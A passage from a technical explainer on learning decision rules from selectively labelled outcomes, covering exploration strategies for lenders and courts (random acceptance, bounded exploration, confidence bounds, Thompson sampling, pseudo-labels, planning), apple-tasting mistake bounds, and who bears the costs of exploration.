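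Every learner started from a model trained on 500 randomly chosen people with known outcomes, so the deterministic rule didn't begin with a biased sample. It did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After about step 100 of 200, they also led in accumulated utility, the average gain per case since the start, having made up for the utility lost to early exploration. Even without a fairness penalty, they accepted white and other defendants at more similar rates than the deterministic rule. With a large enough penalty, they reached equal rates, with some loss of utility.

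Each step of this experiment drew 4,096 cases at random from a training set of a few thousand people. Over the hundred steps it took for the gains from exploration to outweigh its losses, the learners considered the same people dozens of times. A real court would need hundreds of thousands of different defendants to make as many decisions.

The experiment also treats the COMPAS records as the complete truth. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset probably has selective labels, and that learning about the true population would require using their method in practice. If the records leave out people whom judges kept in jail, a learner can't learn anything about them by exploring the records.

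The simulated court's goal is also uncertain. The paper says that y indicates rearrest and that d determines whether a person is released on parole. A release has utility y − c, so read literally, the court gains 0.4 when it releases someone who is then rearrested and loses 0.6 when it releases someone who isn't. Kilbertus's thesis has the same wording. The original data do use 1 for reoffending. Responsibly's *Demo*, an analysis of ProPublica's data in the documentation of a software package, counts 2,809 people with a value of 1 and 3,363 with 0.

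Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) use the same records in *Don't Throw It Away!* and state that they reversed the labels, so that 1 means no reoffending. Kilbertus and colleagues may have done this too without mentioning it. It makes little difference to the comparison between learning methods, because either version is a valid problem with selective labels. But if Kilbertus and colleagues didn't reverse the labels, their utility figures don't measure how well such a policy would serve a court.

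### Learning from rejected applicants

The lender in the weighted example used only the number of people it rejected, but it also has their applications. Rateike and colleagues criticise the method of Kilbertus and colleagues for ignoring the information in those applications. They argue that a learner that relies only on weighted outcomes is unstable, because the same person may get different decisions depending on how training happened to start and on when they apply.

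The lender can't learn from applications alone whether people in band B repay, but it can learn which features tend to occur together. A model already trained on these patterns may need fewer outcomes to learn to predict repayment. FairAll, a method by Rateike and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress each person's features into a short code and reconstruct the features from it. The method first trains the network on a large pool of people whose outcomes are unknown, such as everyone who finished high school in a given year, including those who never applied to the university in question. It then makes decisions in rounds, training an exploring policy on the codes and updating the network after each round with data from both accepted and rejected applicants.

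Rateike and colleagues avoid much of the weighting by training the network to reconstruct the decision-maker's gain instead of the outcome. A rejected applicant has no recorded outcome, but the gain from rejecting them is 0, so every applicant has a value to train on. The method needs inverse propensity weights only for a separate part of the model, which predicts what each rejected person would have done if accepted.

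They tested this on the COMPAS records, a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, and a US health survey of 17,570 people, where the decision was whom to offer extra care. The initial policies revealed outcomes for only 10 to 18% of people. The table gives the utility accumulated over 200 steps, multiplied by 100 and averaged over ten runs.

| Method | COMPAS | Credit | Health survey |
|---|---|---|---|
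| FairAll, both phases | 6.2 | 20.3 | 8.0 |
| FairAll without the first phase | 5.1 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| Same network, but only accepted people in the second phase | 2.3 | 16.3 | 5.6 |
| Weighted logistic policy with fairness penalty | 3.6 | 19.4 | 6.8 |
| Weighted logistic policy without fairness penalty | 4.6 | 20.4 | 7.6 |

Leaving the rejected applicants out of the second phase reduced utility on every dataset, and the network then did worse than a simple logistic policy. This fits the argument that weights cause more trouble when a complicated model has to rely on them throughout. FairAll's advantage over the logistic policies is less consistent. It beat the logistic policy with a fairness penalty on all three datasets, but the one without the penalty did as well on the credit data and almost as well on the health survey. FairAll had smaller disparities between groups than either logistic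 policy. The logistic policies also differ from the method of Kilbertus and colleagues, because Rateike and colleagues trained them to minimise a weighted prediction error instead of maximising utility directly.

The evidence that FairAll is more stable is weaker than the evidence that it earns more. Between steps 125 and 200, the gap in acceptance rates between groups typically varied by 1.0 to 3.0 percentage points with FairAll, depending on the dataset, and by 1.8 to 3.6 with the logistic policy that had a fairness penalty. But these figures varied so much across the ten runs that the improvement could partly be luck. The gap was steadiest with the network that ignored rejected applicants, which also earned the least.

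Rateike and colleagues also make strong assumptions, namely that people's true merit doesn't depend on their group, that recorded outcomes are a biased measure of this merit, and that the population stays the same over time. Their method requires many records that include sensitive attributes such as race or gender, which privacy rules may not allow the decision-maker to keep. It also still needs a policy that explores, because the part of the model that predicts outcomes can learn only from accepted people.

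### How training removes the randomness

A policy that starts out exploring may soon explore very little. The most profitable acceptance probability is always 0 or 1 unless a group exactly breaks even, and the update formula doesn't include the value of what the lender learns from a trial loan. For a logistic policy with a separate parameter for each band, the average update to a band's parameter is proportional to π(1 − π)(p − c), where π is its current acceptance probability and p its repayment rate. If the policy starts at one half and each step adds exactly this average update, band C's acceptance probability falls to 10% after about 80 steps, 1% after 650 and 0.1% after 6,100. Band C should be rejected, but early bad luck can push band B down too, and the factor π then makes its recovery slow. Getting back to one half takes band B about 100 steps from 10%, but 7,600 steps from 0.1%.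 For a lender that retrains once a month, that is more than 600 years, even though the policy is formally exploring the whole time. The lender can avoid this by never letting any acceptance probability fall below, say, 5%, but it then has to keep making some bad loans in band C.

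## Methods for choosing which uncertain cases to accept

A minimum acceptance probability of 5% applies equally to bands B and C, although of the two only band B is worth lending to. Other methods are designed to make fewer trial loans, or to make them where the lender still has something to learn.

### Random acceptance at a fixed or falling rate

The simplest method, which bandit researchers call ε-greedy, requires the lender to choose only a rate, ε. The lender accepts every applicant who qualifies under its model and a random share ε of the rest. This eventually corrects the lender's estimate for every band, as accepting every n-th rejected applicant does.

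The lender can limit its continuing losses in band C by lowering the exploration rate over time, but if the rate falls too fast, exploration stops before it corrects any errors. The table shows the expected number of trial loans in a band that the lender's model rejects.

| Acceptance rate for the t-th rejected applicant | Trial loans in the first 1,000 | Trial loans in the first million |
|---|---|---|
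| 5% | 50 | 50,000 |
| 1/√t | 62 | 2,000 |
| 1/t | 7.5 | 14 |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With a rate of 1/t², every applicant has a positive chance of acceptance, but the lender can expect fewer than two trial loans in the band's entire future, so it can stay wrong about the band forever. The number of trial loans grows without limit only if the rates add up to infinity, as they do in the other three rows. A rate of 1/t just meets this condition, but 14 loans in a million applicants are too few to be of much practical use.

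The schedule for lowering the exploration rate can matter a lot. Pacchiano and colleagues compared their method with ε-greedy, letting ε-greedy's exploration rate fall to 0.1% by the last of 2,000 rounds. They call this an unfair advantage for ε-greedy, but say its results were too poor to plot without the decrease.

### Limiting how far below the cutoff to explore

If a lender accepts applicants below its cutoff at random, one far below the cutoff has the same chance as one who just missed it. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2021) proposes considering only those whose scores are above a lower bound, and accepting them with an exploration probability ε.

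In this model, qualified applicants would repay and unqualified ones would default. Each group has its own distribution of scores. The lender knows the shape of both distributions but has to estimate one parameter of each, such as the mean. It then sets the cutoff that would misclassify the fewest people if its estimates were right.

Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that only exploits ends up overestimating both parameters, so it sets its cutoff too high. Suppose the true means are 7 for unqualified applicants and 10 for qualified ones, as in their simulations, and that the two groups are equally large and both have bell-curve distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The best cutoff is then 8.5, halfway between the means.

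Suppose the lender starts with the correct cutoff, 8.5. It accepts only applicants who score above that, so the unqualified applicants it accepts average 8.94 and the qualified ones average 10.14. If it treats these averages as the true means of the two groups, it moves the cutoff to their midpoint, 9.54. Repeating this with the next round's data moves the cutoff to 10.19. The lender then rejects 58% of qualified applicants, up from 7%.

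This failure depends on the lender ignoring how it selected its data. Only one bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 has an average of 8.94 above a cutoff of 8.5, and its mean is 7. A lender that knew the curve's shape and standard deviation, as the model assumes, could therefore infer the mean and keep the right cutoff without exploring. The theorem is about a naive learner and doesn't show that the data lack the necessary information. In practice, though, few lenders would trust an estimate of the whole distribution that relied on the exact shape of its upper tail.

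The lender can also fix the problem by accepting each applicant below the cutoff with probability ε, as long as it keeps only a random share ε of its data from above the cutoff when it updates. Otherwise high scorers would be overrepresented. Inverse propensity weighting corrects the same imbalance without discarding data.

Bounded exploration needs a different correction, because the lender never sees anyone below the bound. The lender picks a reference point ω in its estimated distribution of unqualified scores, for example the median. It then sets the lower bound LB so that

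F(LB) = 2F(ω) − F(θ)

where θ is the cutoff and F(x) is the estimated share of unqualified applicants who score below x. This makes ω the midpoint of the unqualified applicants between the bound and the cutoff. If the estimate is right, about half of the defaults in this range will be above ω and half below. If most of them are above ω, the estimate is too low and the lender raises it.

When the estimates in the example are correct, a median reference point gives a bound of 5.5. Using the 60th percentile instead raises the bound to about 6.4, which excludes 27% of unqualified applicants from exploration and almost none of the qualified ones.

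Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates move towards the true values on average and eventually converge to them. The theorem requires both distributions to have a single peak, the exploration probability to stay positive, and the cutoff to stay between the two groups' reference points. The lender must also know everything about each distribution except one parameter. An extension covers bell curves with two unknown parameters.

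The bound can do harm when these assumptions fail. They would fail in Kilbertus and colleagues' simulated population with two profitable ranges of scores, where the useful outcomes lay far below the cutoff.

In simulations with normal distributions, the exploitation-only learner's estimates stayed too high, while bounded exploration and unbounded random exploration both reached the true values. Unbounded exploration reached them faster and made fewer wrong decisions in total. Bounded exploration learned even more slowly when it used the 60th percentile instead of the median. But it did better than unbounded exploration when Yang and colleagues gave each wrong decision a weight that grew exponentially with the distance between the person's score and the cutoff.

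This weighting strongly favours a method that stays near the cutoff, and it doesn't obviously suit a lender. People with lower scores default more often, but if all loans are the same size, a default costs the lender the same at any score. The weights make more sense where mistakes on lower-scoring applicants can also do more damage.

The method also worked on census and credit-score data, though with limits. In the census data, the learner predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year, starting from a biased estimate based on the first 2.5% of the records. Bounded exploration reduced the errors for both white and non-white people. But the non-white group had only 1,080 high earners, and the estimate for them was still inaccurate at the end of the data. It converged after the researchers added simulated people from the same distribution. The method also requires combining several features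 into a single score, which reduced performance by about 5%.

### Small loans as cheaper trials

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, add intermediate actions that test an applicant without full acceptance, such as a small loan or an internship. These cost less when they go wrong but are less informative, because someone who repays a small loan might still default on a large one. In their model, qualified people always pass the trial and unqualified people pass with probability γ.

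Suppose γ is one half. In band C, the 50% who would repay a full loan also repay a small one, and so do half of the others, so 75% of small loans are repaid. This is above the break-even rate of 67%. A lender that treated small loans like full ones would therefore start lending to band C. If it knows γ, it can correct the observed rate q:

p = (q − γ)/(1 − γ) = (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 50%

The correction doubles the sampling error in q. The lender needs three times as many small loans as full loans to estimate band C's repayment rate with the same precision. Small loans are therefore cheaper overall if each one costs less than a third as much as a full trial loan.

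Yang and colleagues compare the two kinds of trial in a model with two stages, where the lender explores in the first stage and uses what it has learned in the second. They prove that full loans bring the second-stage cutoff closer to the best one on average. They also give a condition under which small loans have the lower total cost:

(1 − N₂/N₁)(Hα₀ − Mα₁) ≥ S(1 − γ)α₀

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two stages, and α₀ and α₁ are the shares of unqualified and qualified people. H is the loss on a full loan that defaults, S is the loss on a small loan that defaults, and M is the gain missed by rejecting a qualified person.

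Suppose 60% of applicants are unqualified, H is 2/3, M is 1/3, S is a tenth of H and γ is one half. With 1,000 applicants in the first stage, the condition holds only if the second stage has at most 925. This restriction is odd because exploration is most useful when many applicants are still to come. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though. In experiments on the census and credit data with 500 people in each stage, small trials still had the lower total cost, but they corrected the estimates more slowly.

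The paper's explanation of the condition also reverses the meaning of γ. By the paper's definition, a high γ means that more unqualified people pass the trial unnoticed, but the explanation treats it as a sign that the trial is good at identifying them. A high γ helps satisfy the condition only because fewer small loans default.

### Accepting when the rate could plausibly be high enough

The methods so far don't account for how much the lender already knows about a band. Under an optimistic rule, the lender estimates a plausible range for each band's repayment rate and accepts the band if the upper end of that range, called the upper confidence bound, reaches c.

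Suppose three of five trial loans in band B were repaid. The estimated repayment rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/5), or about 22 percentage points. Two standard errors above the estimate is more than 100%, so the lender accepts band B, which a greedy lender would reject.

In band C, the estimate will be near 50%. After n loans, two standard errors come to 1/√n, so the upper end of the interval is at least two thirds only while n is at most 36. The lender therefore stops after about 36 loans, having lost about 6 units.

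A range of two standard errors has two weaknesses. If the first borrower defaults, the estimate is 0% and so is its standard error, so the range shrinks to nothing and the lender quits. Even later, every new loan gives bad luck another chance to push the upper end for band B below c, and after that there are no new data. A standard fix is to accept when

p̂ + √(2 ln t / n) ≥ c

where p̂ is the share of the band's n loans that were repaid, and t is the number of applicants from the band so far. The margin now depends only on n and t, and it slowly grows while the lender is rejecting people. Eventually it becomes large enough for another trial loan, so no mistake is permanent.

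In band C, with p̂ at 50%, the optimistic lender accepts applicants while n is below 72 ln t. It makes about 660 loans among the first 10,000 applicants and 1,000 among the first million, whereas accepting 5% at random would mean 500 and 50,000 loans. The optimistic lender's regret therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of applicants. An ε-greedy lender could match this with an exploration rate of about 72/t, but the 72 depends on how far band C's repayment rate is below c, which the lender doesn't know in advance.

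The same idea works for models that share parameters between bands. For example, the lender that fits a straight line to repayments in the two halves of band A has a standard error of 8.6 points on its prediction for band B after 100 loans in each half. If bad luck makes that prediction 64%, the upper end is still 81%, so the lender makes loans in band B and gets direct evidence. Band C is further from the data, so the prediction for it has a standard error of 24 points. Even if that prediction is correct at 50%, the upper end is 98%, and the lender makes loans there too. After 1,000 loans in each half of band A, the upper end for band C would be 65%, and the lender could reject the band without having lent to anyone in it.

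All of this again assumes that the line has the right shape. Slow feedback is a more practical problem. Suppose band C has 100 applicants a month and a loan takes a year to show its outcome. An optimistic lender with no information about the band would make 1,200 loans there before seeing any results, and would lose 200 units on them. It therefore needs a separate limit on the number of outstanding trial loans.

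### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling uses randomness instead of an upper limit. For each applicant, the lender draws a repayment rate at random from its current beliefs about the applicant's band and accepts if the draw is at least c. The applicant's chance of acceptance therefore equals the lender's probability that lending to the band is worthwhile.

Suppose the lender initially considers every repayment rate equally likely. After three repayments and two defaults in band B, it believes there is a 32% chance that the rate is at least two thirds, so it accepts 32% of applicants. In band C, the chance is 12% after five repayments in ten loans, about 1% after 20 in 40, and less than 0.1% after 50 in 100. Exploration declines as evidence accumulates, so the lender doesn't need to choose a schedule for reducing it. In a logistic policy trained for profit, by contrast, the acceptance probability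 can become tiny after very little evidence.

Thompson sampling also works better when feedback is slow. Before the first outcomes arrive, the lender with no information accepts a third of band C, or 400 people in the first year instead of 1,200. The lender can then use the outcomes for inverse propensity weighting.

The method depends on the lender having reasonable starting beliefs. A lender with a Beta(1,9) prior expects one applicant in ten to repay and assigns a probability of 1 in 19,683 to a repayment rate of at least two thirds. It would therefore wait for about 20,000 applicants, on average, before making its first loan. With the same prior, a lender that accepts every twentieth applicant needs 850 applicants to correct its mistake. A lender using the formula with ln t, which has no prior, would begin lending immediately.

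### Optimism for neural networks

A neural network usually has no simple formula for the plausible range of its predictions. Some methods, such as NeuralUCB, add an uncertainty bonus to a trained network's predictions. Pacchiano and colleagues object that the network may have learned to ignore a feature that matters, and that a bonus added afterwards may then not produce the necessary exploration.

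Their method, Pseudo-Label Optimism or PLOT, builds the optimism into training. It accepts everyone in the first batch of applicants. For each later batch, it does the following:

1. Train a network on the real outcomes so far.
2. Find the applicants whom this network would reject, and pick a random share of them.
3. Copy the network and continue training the copy on the old data plus the chosen applicants, labelled as if they had repaid.
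4. Accept the applicants for whom the copy predicts repayment.
5. Discard the invented labels and add the real outcomes of the accepted applicants to the data.

One invented repayment can change the prediction when the lender has little evidence about people like the applicant, but not when it has already seen many similar people default. Suppose the model just counts repayments in each band. If three out of five loans in a band were repaid, the invented repayment makes it four out of six, which is the break-even rate of two thirds, so the lender accepts. In band C, 50 out of 100 becomes 51 out of 101, and the lender still rejects.

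The same arithmetic shows a weakness. There is a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten loans in band B are repaid. One invented repayment then raises the estimated repayment rate to 64% at most, so the lender rejects the band. If the method tests one applicant at a time, the lender keeps rejecting it, because the effect of one extra label fades faster than the uncertainty does. Several invented repayments in the same batch might raise the estimate enough for the lender to accept the band again, so the method's optimism depends partly on the batch size.

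Pacchiano and colleagues prove that regret grows only logarithmically for a version of PLOT that trains only on past cases near the current applicant. The theorem requires that the weight on the invented labels rise at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, that similar people have similar chances of repaying, and that nobody's chance be too close to one half, the break-even rate in their setting.

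The experiments used simpler settings, fixing the weight at 1 and using all past cases. They covered census incomes, responses to bank marketing, and images of handwritten digits, where accepting was correct only for a 5. Each run had 2,000 batches of 32 cases. PLOT's regret was competitive with that of greedy learning, NeuralUCB, and ε-greedy with its favourable schedule on all three datasets. It was the lowest on the digits. PLOT's results also varied less than those of greedy learning and NeuralUCB, although each method had only five runs.

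Among the cases the ordinary network would have rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one. Random acceptance would accept both at the same rate, so the invented labels do more than add noise. But the theorem doesn't cover the version of PLOT that produced these results.

### Planning ahead

Unlike an optimistic lender, the lender in Wei's model weighs the cost of a trial loan against future gains, discounted by a factor γ per applicant (unrelated to the γ for small loans). One step of Wei's proof shows why this lender's best cutoff starts lenient and then tightens.

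Suppose the lender's estimate is p̂ after n outcomes, and it plans to make one more loan and then decide for good. Suppose also that a repayment would bring the estimate above c and a default would leave it below. The value of this plan is

(p̂ − c)(1 + γp̂/(1 − γ)) + γp̂(1 − p̂)/((1 − γ)(n + 1))

The first part is negative when p̂ is below c. The second part is always positive and comes from the information in the next outcome, which lets the lender continue after a repayment and quit after a default. With p̂ = c = 2/3 and γ = 0.99, this information is worth 5.5 units when n is 3, but only 0.07 units when n is 300. The lender can therefore accept an estimate slightly below c, by a margin that shrinks as n grows.

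A longer plan can justify more leniency. Suppose a lender has seen three repayments in five loans and plans to make ten more, continuing after that only if its estimate of the repayment rate has reached the break-even rate of two thirds. It expects to lose 0.6 units on the ten loans and gain 3.3 on the later ones. If it had instead seen 30 repayments in 50 loans, its estimate would also be 60%, but even ten repayments in a row would raise the estimate only to the break-even rate. The lender would then expect the same plan to lose 0.6 units, with no gain from later loans to offset the loss.

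Wei's general proof extends this argument to the best possible plan. When an estimate already rests on many outcomes, the next outcome changes it less and so is less likely to change the lender's decision. For any given estimate, the value of continuing therefore stays the same or falls as outcomes accumulate.

The policy requires a discount factor and a prior, and it treats all applicants as alike. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends it to applicants with different features. If there are finitely many combinations of features, the lender runs a separate copy of the policy for each. This is optimal when outcomes for one combination don't help predict outcomes for the others, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Ten features with four values each produce over a million combinations, each needing its own trial loans.

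For the general case, Wei uses a classifier and refits it to random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) to see how much its predictions vary. This gives the policy an estimate and a measure of how much evidence supports it. In Wei's experiments, without tuning, the policies for finitely many combinations achieved consistently higher utility than the alternatives. The general version was less sensitive to its settings than other methods.

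### Learning from lenient and strict officers

Sometimes a lender already has outcomes for people whom its usual rule would reject, because its loan officers disagree. If chance determines which officer handles an application, similar people get different decisions, and the lender can observe outcomes for applicants whom a lenient officer approved but a stricter one would have rejected.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the loan officer as an instrumental variable, something that affects who gets a loan but has no other connection with repayment. Officers must differ in whom they accept, and applicants with the same recorded features must be assigned to them at random. Apart from deciding who gets a loan, officers must not affect repayment, for example by setting the interest rate or helping with missed payments.

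Suppose two officers each handle 100 applicants with identical files. The strict one accepts 30, of whom 27 repay. The lenient one accepts 80, of whom 60 repay. The repayment rate among all such applicants must be between 60% and 80%, depending on how many of the 20 people the lenient officer rejected would have repaid. The strict officer's results alone would give a range of 27% to 97%. If the break-even repayment rate is two thirds, even the range of 60% to 80% is too wide to tell whether these applicants are worth accepting.

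The lenient officer made 50 more loans than the strict one and got 33 more repayments. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, 66% of the extra borrowers repaid, which is just below break-even. The lender can use this rate by itself to judge whether the strict officer should approve more loans.

Chen and colleagues give a condition under which this 66% is also the repayment rate of the whole group. The condition holds if the files contain everything that helps predict repayment, or if all officers use their private information in the same way, so that it adds the same amount to each officer's probability of accepting a given applicant. In the example, the files can't contain everything, because the strict officer's borrowers repay more often than the lenient one's. They think the condition is often implausible and also provide a method that uses only the range. This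 method trains a model to do as well as possible under the least favourable repayment rates within that range.

When a decision-maker may have seen more than the recorded data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only ranges for how accurate and fair an algorithm could be. To get exact answers, it assumes that nothing unrecorded affects which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of person has a chance of acceptance above some fixed positive minimum.

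Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten officers who based their decisions partly on a hidden variable related to repayment, then deleted the outcomes of the applicants these officers rejected. The method that used only the range predicted repayment best, and its advantage grew with the influence of the hidden variable. It outperformed the exact method even when the condition for exact answers held, probably because the exact method divides one noisy estimate by another. Inverse propensity weighting based on the recorded features did about as well as no correction.

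The officers in this experiment were simulated. The approach also can't help with people whom every officer rejects. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating cases that experts consistently reject as failures, but if every officer wrongly rejected band B, this would label those cases as failures and confirm the mistake.

### The same two bands under each method

Suppose borrowers have repaid three of five loans in band B and 50 of 100 in band C. Suppose also that the lower bound for bounded exploration falls between the two bands. The table shows what share of the next applicants each method would accept.

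| Method | Band B | Band C | What the method relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random acceptance at 5% | 5% | 5% | Enough applicants and time |
| Bounded exploration at 5% | 5% | None | Known shape of the score distributions |
| Upper confidence bound, two standard errors | All | None | A plausible range that contains the true rate |
| Thompson sampling | 32% | Under 0.1% | Reasonable starting beliefs |
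| Pseudo-labels, one at a time | All | None | A model that recognises which applicants are alike |
| Wei's policy, γ = 0.99 | All | None | A prior, a discount factor and similar applicants within a band |
| Differences between officers | No new loans | No new loans | Random assignment and some lenient officers |

The methods that use the evidence best also suffer most when the model is wrong. Suppose band C contains a small group of excellent applicants whom the model doesn't distinguish from the rest. The upper confidence bound, the pseudo-labels and Wei's policy would all have good reason to stop lending to the band, and would then never find this group. Random acceptance would keep producing a few loans from it, so the lender could discover the group later with a more detailed model. A lender could therefore use an optimistic rule for most decisions and randomly accept perhaps one in a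 thousand of the applicants it would reject.

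## What exploration costs and who bears the cost

Accepting one in a thousand of the applicants it would otherwise reject costs a lender very little, but at that rate the lender may take years to discover a mistake in its decision rule. Whether to explore faster depends mainly on how likely a mistake is and how many people will apply after the lender finds it.

### When a trial pays for itself

Suppose a lender rejects a type of applicant without knowing whether 50% or 80% of them would repay. The lender breaks even if two thirds repay. If it accepts 5% of the next 1,000 such applicants, it makes 50 loans, which lose about 8.3 units in total if the repayment rate is 50%. If the rate is 80%, lending to all 1,000 would earn 133 units, which the lender misses if it keeps rejecting them.

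Let q be the probability that the type is good. As a rough test, exploring pays if

q · 133 > (1 − q) · 8.3

which holds when q is above about 6%. A lender that is 90% sure it is right to reject these people should therefore still try lending to some of them.

This test ignores the delay before the lender changes its rule. The lender can't go back to the people it turned away during the trial, so it earns the larger sum only on people who apply afterwards. If N people apply afterwards, a good type brings in 6.7 units on the trial loans and 0.133 for each later applicant. The required probability then depends heavily on N.

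| Applicants after the trial | Exploring pays if the chance of a good type is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |

When there are no future applicants, the trial has to pay for itself, so the threshold is 56%, the same as for a greedy lender. As the number of future applicants grows, the threshold falls towards zero. This fits Wei's result that a lender with an unlimited horizon and no discounting should never completely stop accepting people.

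The table assumes that 50 loans are always enough to tell a good type from a bad one, which is nearly true. If the lender accepts the type when at least 34 of the 50 loans are repaid, it wrongly rejects a good type 1.4% of the time and wrongly accepts a bad one 0.8% of the time. With 1,000 later applicants, these errors raise the threshold from 5.6% to 6.5%.

Exploration is less useful to a lender when outcomes are slow. If a loan takes a year to show its result and the lender plans to leave the market a year after the trial ends, the lender will have no later applicants to use what it learned on.

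A costly failure can also reverse the result. Suppose the borrower loses a third of a unit on each default, through collection fees and a damaged credit record, and we add this to the lender's loss. With 1,000 later applicants, the threshold rises from 5.6% to 19%. If the borrower loses two thirds of a unit, as much as the lender, then lending even to the good type produces no gain on average, and the trial isn't justified however many applicants follow. These figures leave out what borrowers gain from loans they repay. Including those gains would lower the threshold again.

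### How many mistakes one-sided feedback forces

The calculation above requires a probability for each possible repayment rate. Learning theorists instead ask how many mistakes a learner must make in the worst case. *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) studies a learner that receives apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Both mistakes count equally, so the break-even rate is one half.

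Their main result starts from a learner that gets full feedback and would discard at most M₋ good apples and taste at most M₊ rotten ones. To use its advice with one-sided feedback, one can taste each apple it would discard with some small probability p. Over T apples, this adds at most pT rotten ones on average. Each of the learner's wrong rejections now takes about 1/p good apples to come to light, which adds M₋/p. The sum of these two costs is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), and the expected number of mistakes is then at most

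M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

With 10,000 apples and M₋ = 1, the learner tastes 1% of the apples it would otherwise discard, and one-sided feedback accounts for at most 200 mistakes. With a million apples, it tastes 0.1%, and one-sided feedback accounts for at most 2,000. This maximum grows with the number of apples, but the maximum per apple falls.

For some problems no learner can do much better than this. Suppose applicants with exactly one profile on an endless list repay their loans, and the lender sees 100 profiles, each 100 times in a row. If it tries every profile once, it makes about 100 bad loans. If it skips one, that may be the profile whose applicants repay, and the lender will have wrongly rejected 100 applications. With full feedback, it could reject everyone until it saw a good outcome and make only one mistake.

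If instead exactly one profile defaults, the lender can accept everyone until the first default and make only one mistake, even with one-sided feedback.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a paper also titled *Apple Tasting*, classified problems by the learner's worst-case number of mistakes. They assume that the learner has a list of possible rules, one of which is always right. Over T applicants, the number of mistakes is then either bounded, proportional to √T, or proportional to T. It stays bounded if there is a limit on how many applicants in a row could each still be the first good one.

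Any finite list of rules meets this condition. The lender can accept an applicant whenever at least one remaining rule would, so it never rejects an applicant who would repay, and each bad loan eliminates at least one rule. With 1,000 rules on the list, the lender makes at most 999 bad loans, however many people apply.

In real lending no rule is always right, since even band A has defaults. For noisy outcomes, Raman and colleagues measure regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule on the list. They prove that regret grows roughly as √T for any problem that is learnable with full feedback. Regret under full feedback has the same worst-case growth rate apart from a logarithmic factor, so when outcomes are noisy enough, not seeing what happens to rejected applicants hinders learning less than one might expect.

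These are worst cases, in which an adversary picks both the applicants and their outcomes. The optimistic lender's regret in band C grew only logarithmically with the number of applicants because the repayment rate there was fixed and well below break-even.

An employer with a pile of applications can also choose whom to interview next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) proved in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* that when the learner picks the order, the worst-case number of mistakes follows one of four patterns as the number of applications, n, increases. It stays bounded, grows without limit but no faster than log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n.

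A lender can make far fewer mistakes if it chooses the order in which it considers applicants. Suppose everyone above some unknown credit score repays and everyone below it defaults. An adversary who picks the order can keep sending applicants from the range the lender is still unsure about, forcing mistakes in proportion to the number of applicants. A lender that picks the order can start at the highest score and work down until the first default, making only that one mistake. With noisy outcomes, though, Devale and colleagues find that the worst case is again about √n or n.

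### Who pays for the information

In band B, about 40 of the 50 people with trial loans repay, and they get credit that the old rule would have denied them. The other ten default, as do about 25 people in band C. The lender loses money on each default, and the borrower may end up with debts and a worse credit record. If the trial leads the lender to accept band B, most of the benefit goes to later applicants who took no part in the trial.

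In other settings, exploration burdens different people. When a court releases a defendant as an experiment, the defendant gains freedom, while the risk falls on people who might become victims of a new crime and who can't refuse it the way a borrower can refuse a trial loan. An insurer explores by investigating claims that look honest, which inconveniences the claimants and gives them nothing in return.

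Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. This description fits a navigation app that sends a driver down a road that may be slow in order to measure the traffic. It fits lending less well, because a rejected applicant usually wants the loan, while the lender would prefer the decision that looks best.

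They also show that one group's presence can change how much exploring another group has to do. In their example, drivers need to cross one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can reach either. An optimistic algorithm soon has plenty of data on the top bridge from the majority, so it sends the minority drivers who can reach both bridges to the bottom one to learn more about it. The majority's presence therefore hurts these drivers if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom bridge is faster.

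Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes. The minority's regret can grow as √T where it would otherwise have stayed bounded, even though the same policy is best for everyone. But the harm in this example is tiny. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by a thousandth of a unit and about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so sending all of them the wrong way would lose 2.5 units in total. The theorem shows that the effect exists and how it scales, but does not show that it is large in practice. The effect also nearly disappears for a greedy learner when the data are diverse enough, though lending data often are not.

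Lenders can also leave exploration to one another. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that someone who watches others explore can keep their own regret bounded if the others use a standard learning algorithm. A bank could do this if it saw its competitors' repayment records.

This can leave everyone worse off. Suppose 1,000 band B applicants will arrive after a trial, but only 100 of them will go to the bank that ran it. The trial is worthwhile for that bank only if the probability that the band is good exceeds 29%, whereas the threshold for the market as a whole is 5.6%. At any probability in between, each bank would rather wait for another to run the trial. A shared trial, with each bank paying in proportion to its later business, would solve this in principle.

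A similar question is which groups of applicants should do the exploring. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) applies John Nash's theory of bargaining, which picks the arrangement with the highest product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. If one plan gives two groups gains of 10 and 2 and another gives them 6 and 5, the theory picks the second because its product is 30 rather than 20, even though the first has the higher total. This is a reasonable way to split a benefit, but it requires estimating what each group would have had without the agreement.

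Medical trials have dealt with consent and randomisation for much longer than lenders have, yet *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) describes the question of how to explore and randomise ethically as understudied. It also notes that adaptive trials can put more of the burden of exploration on some subgroups than on others.

### The dispute over deciding at random

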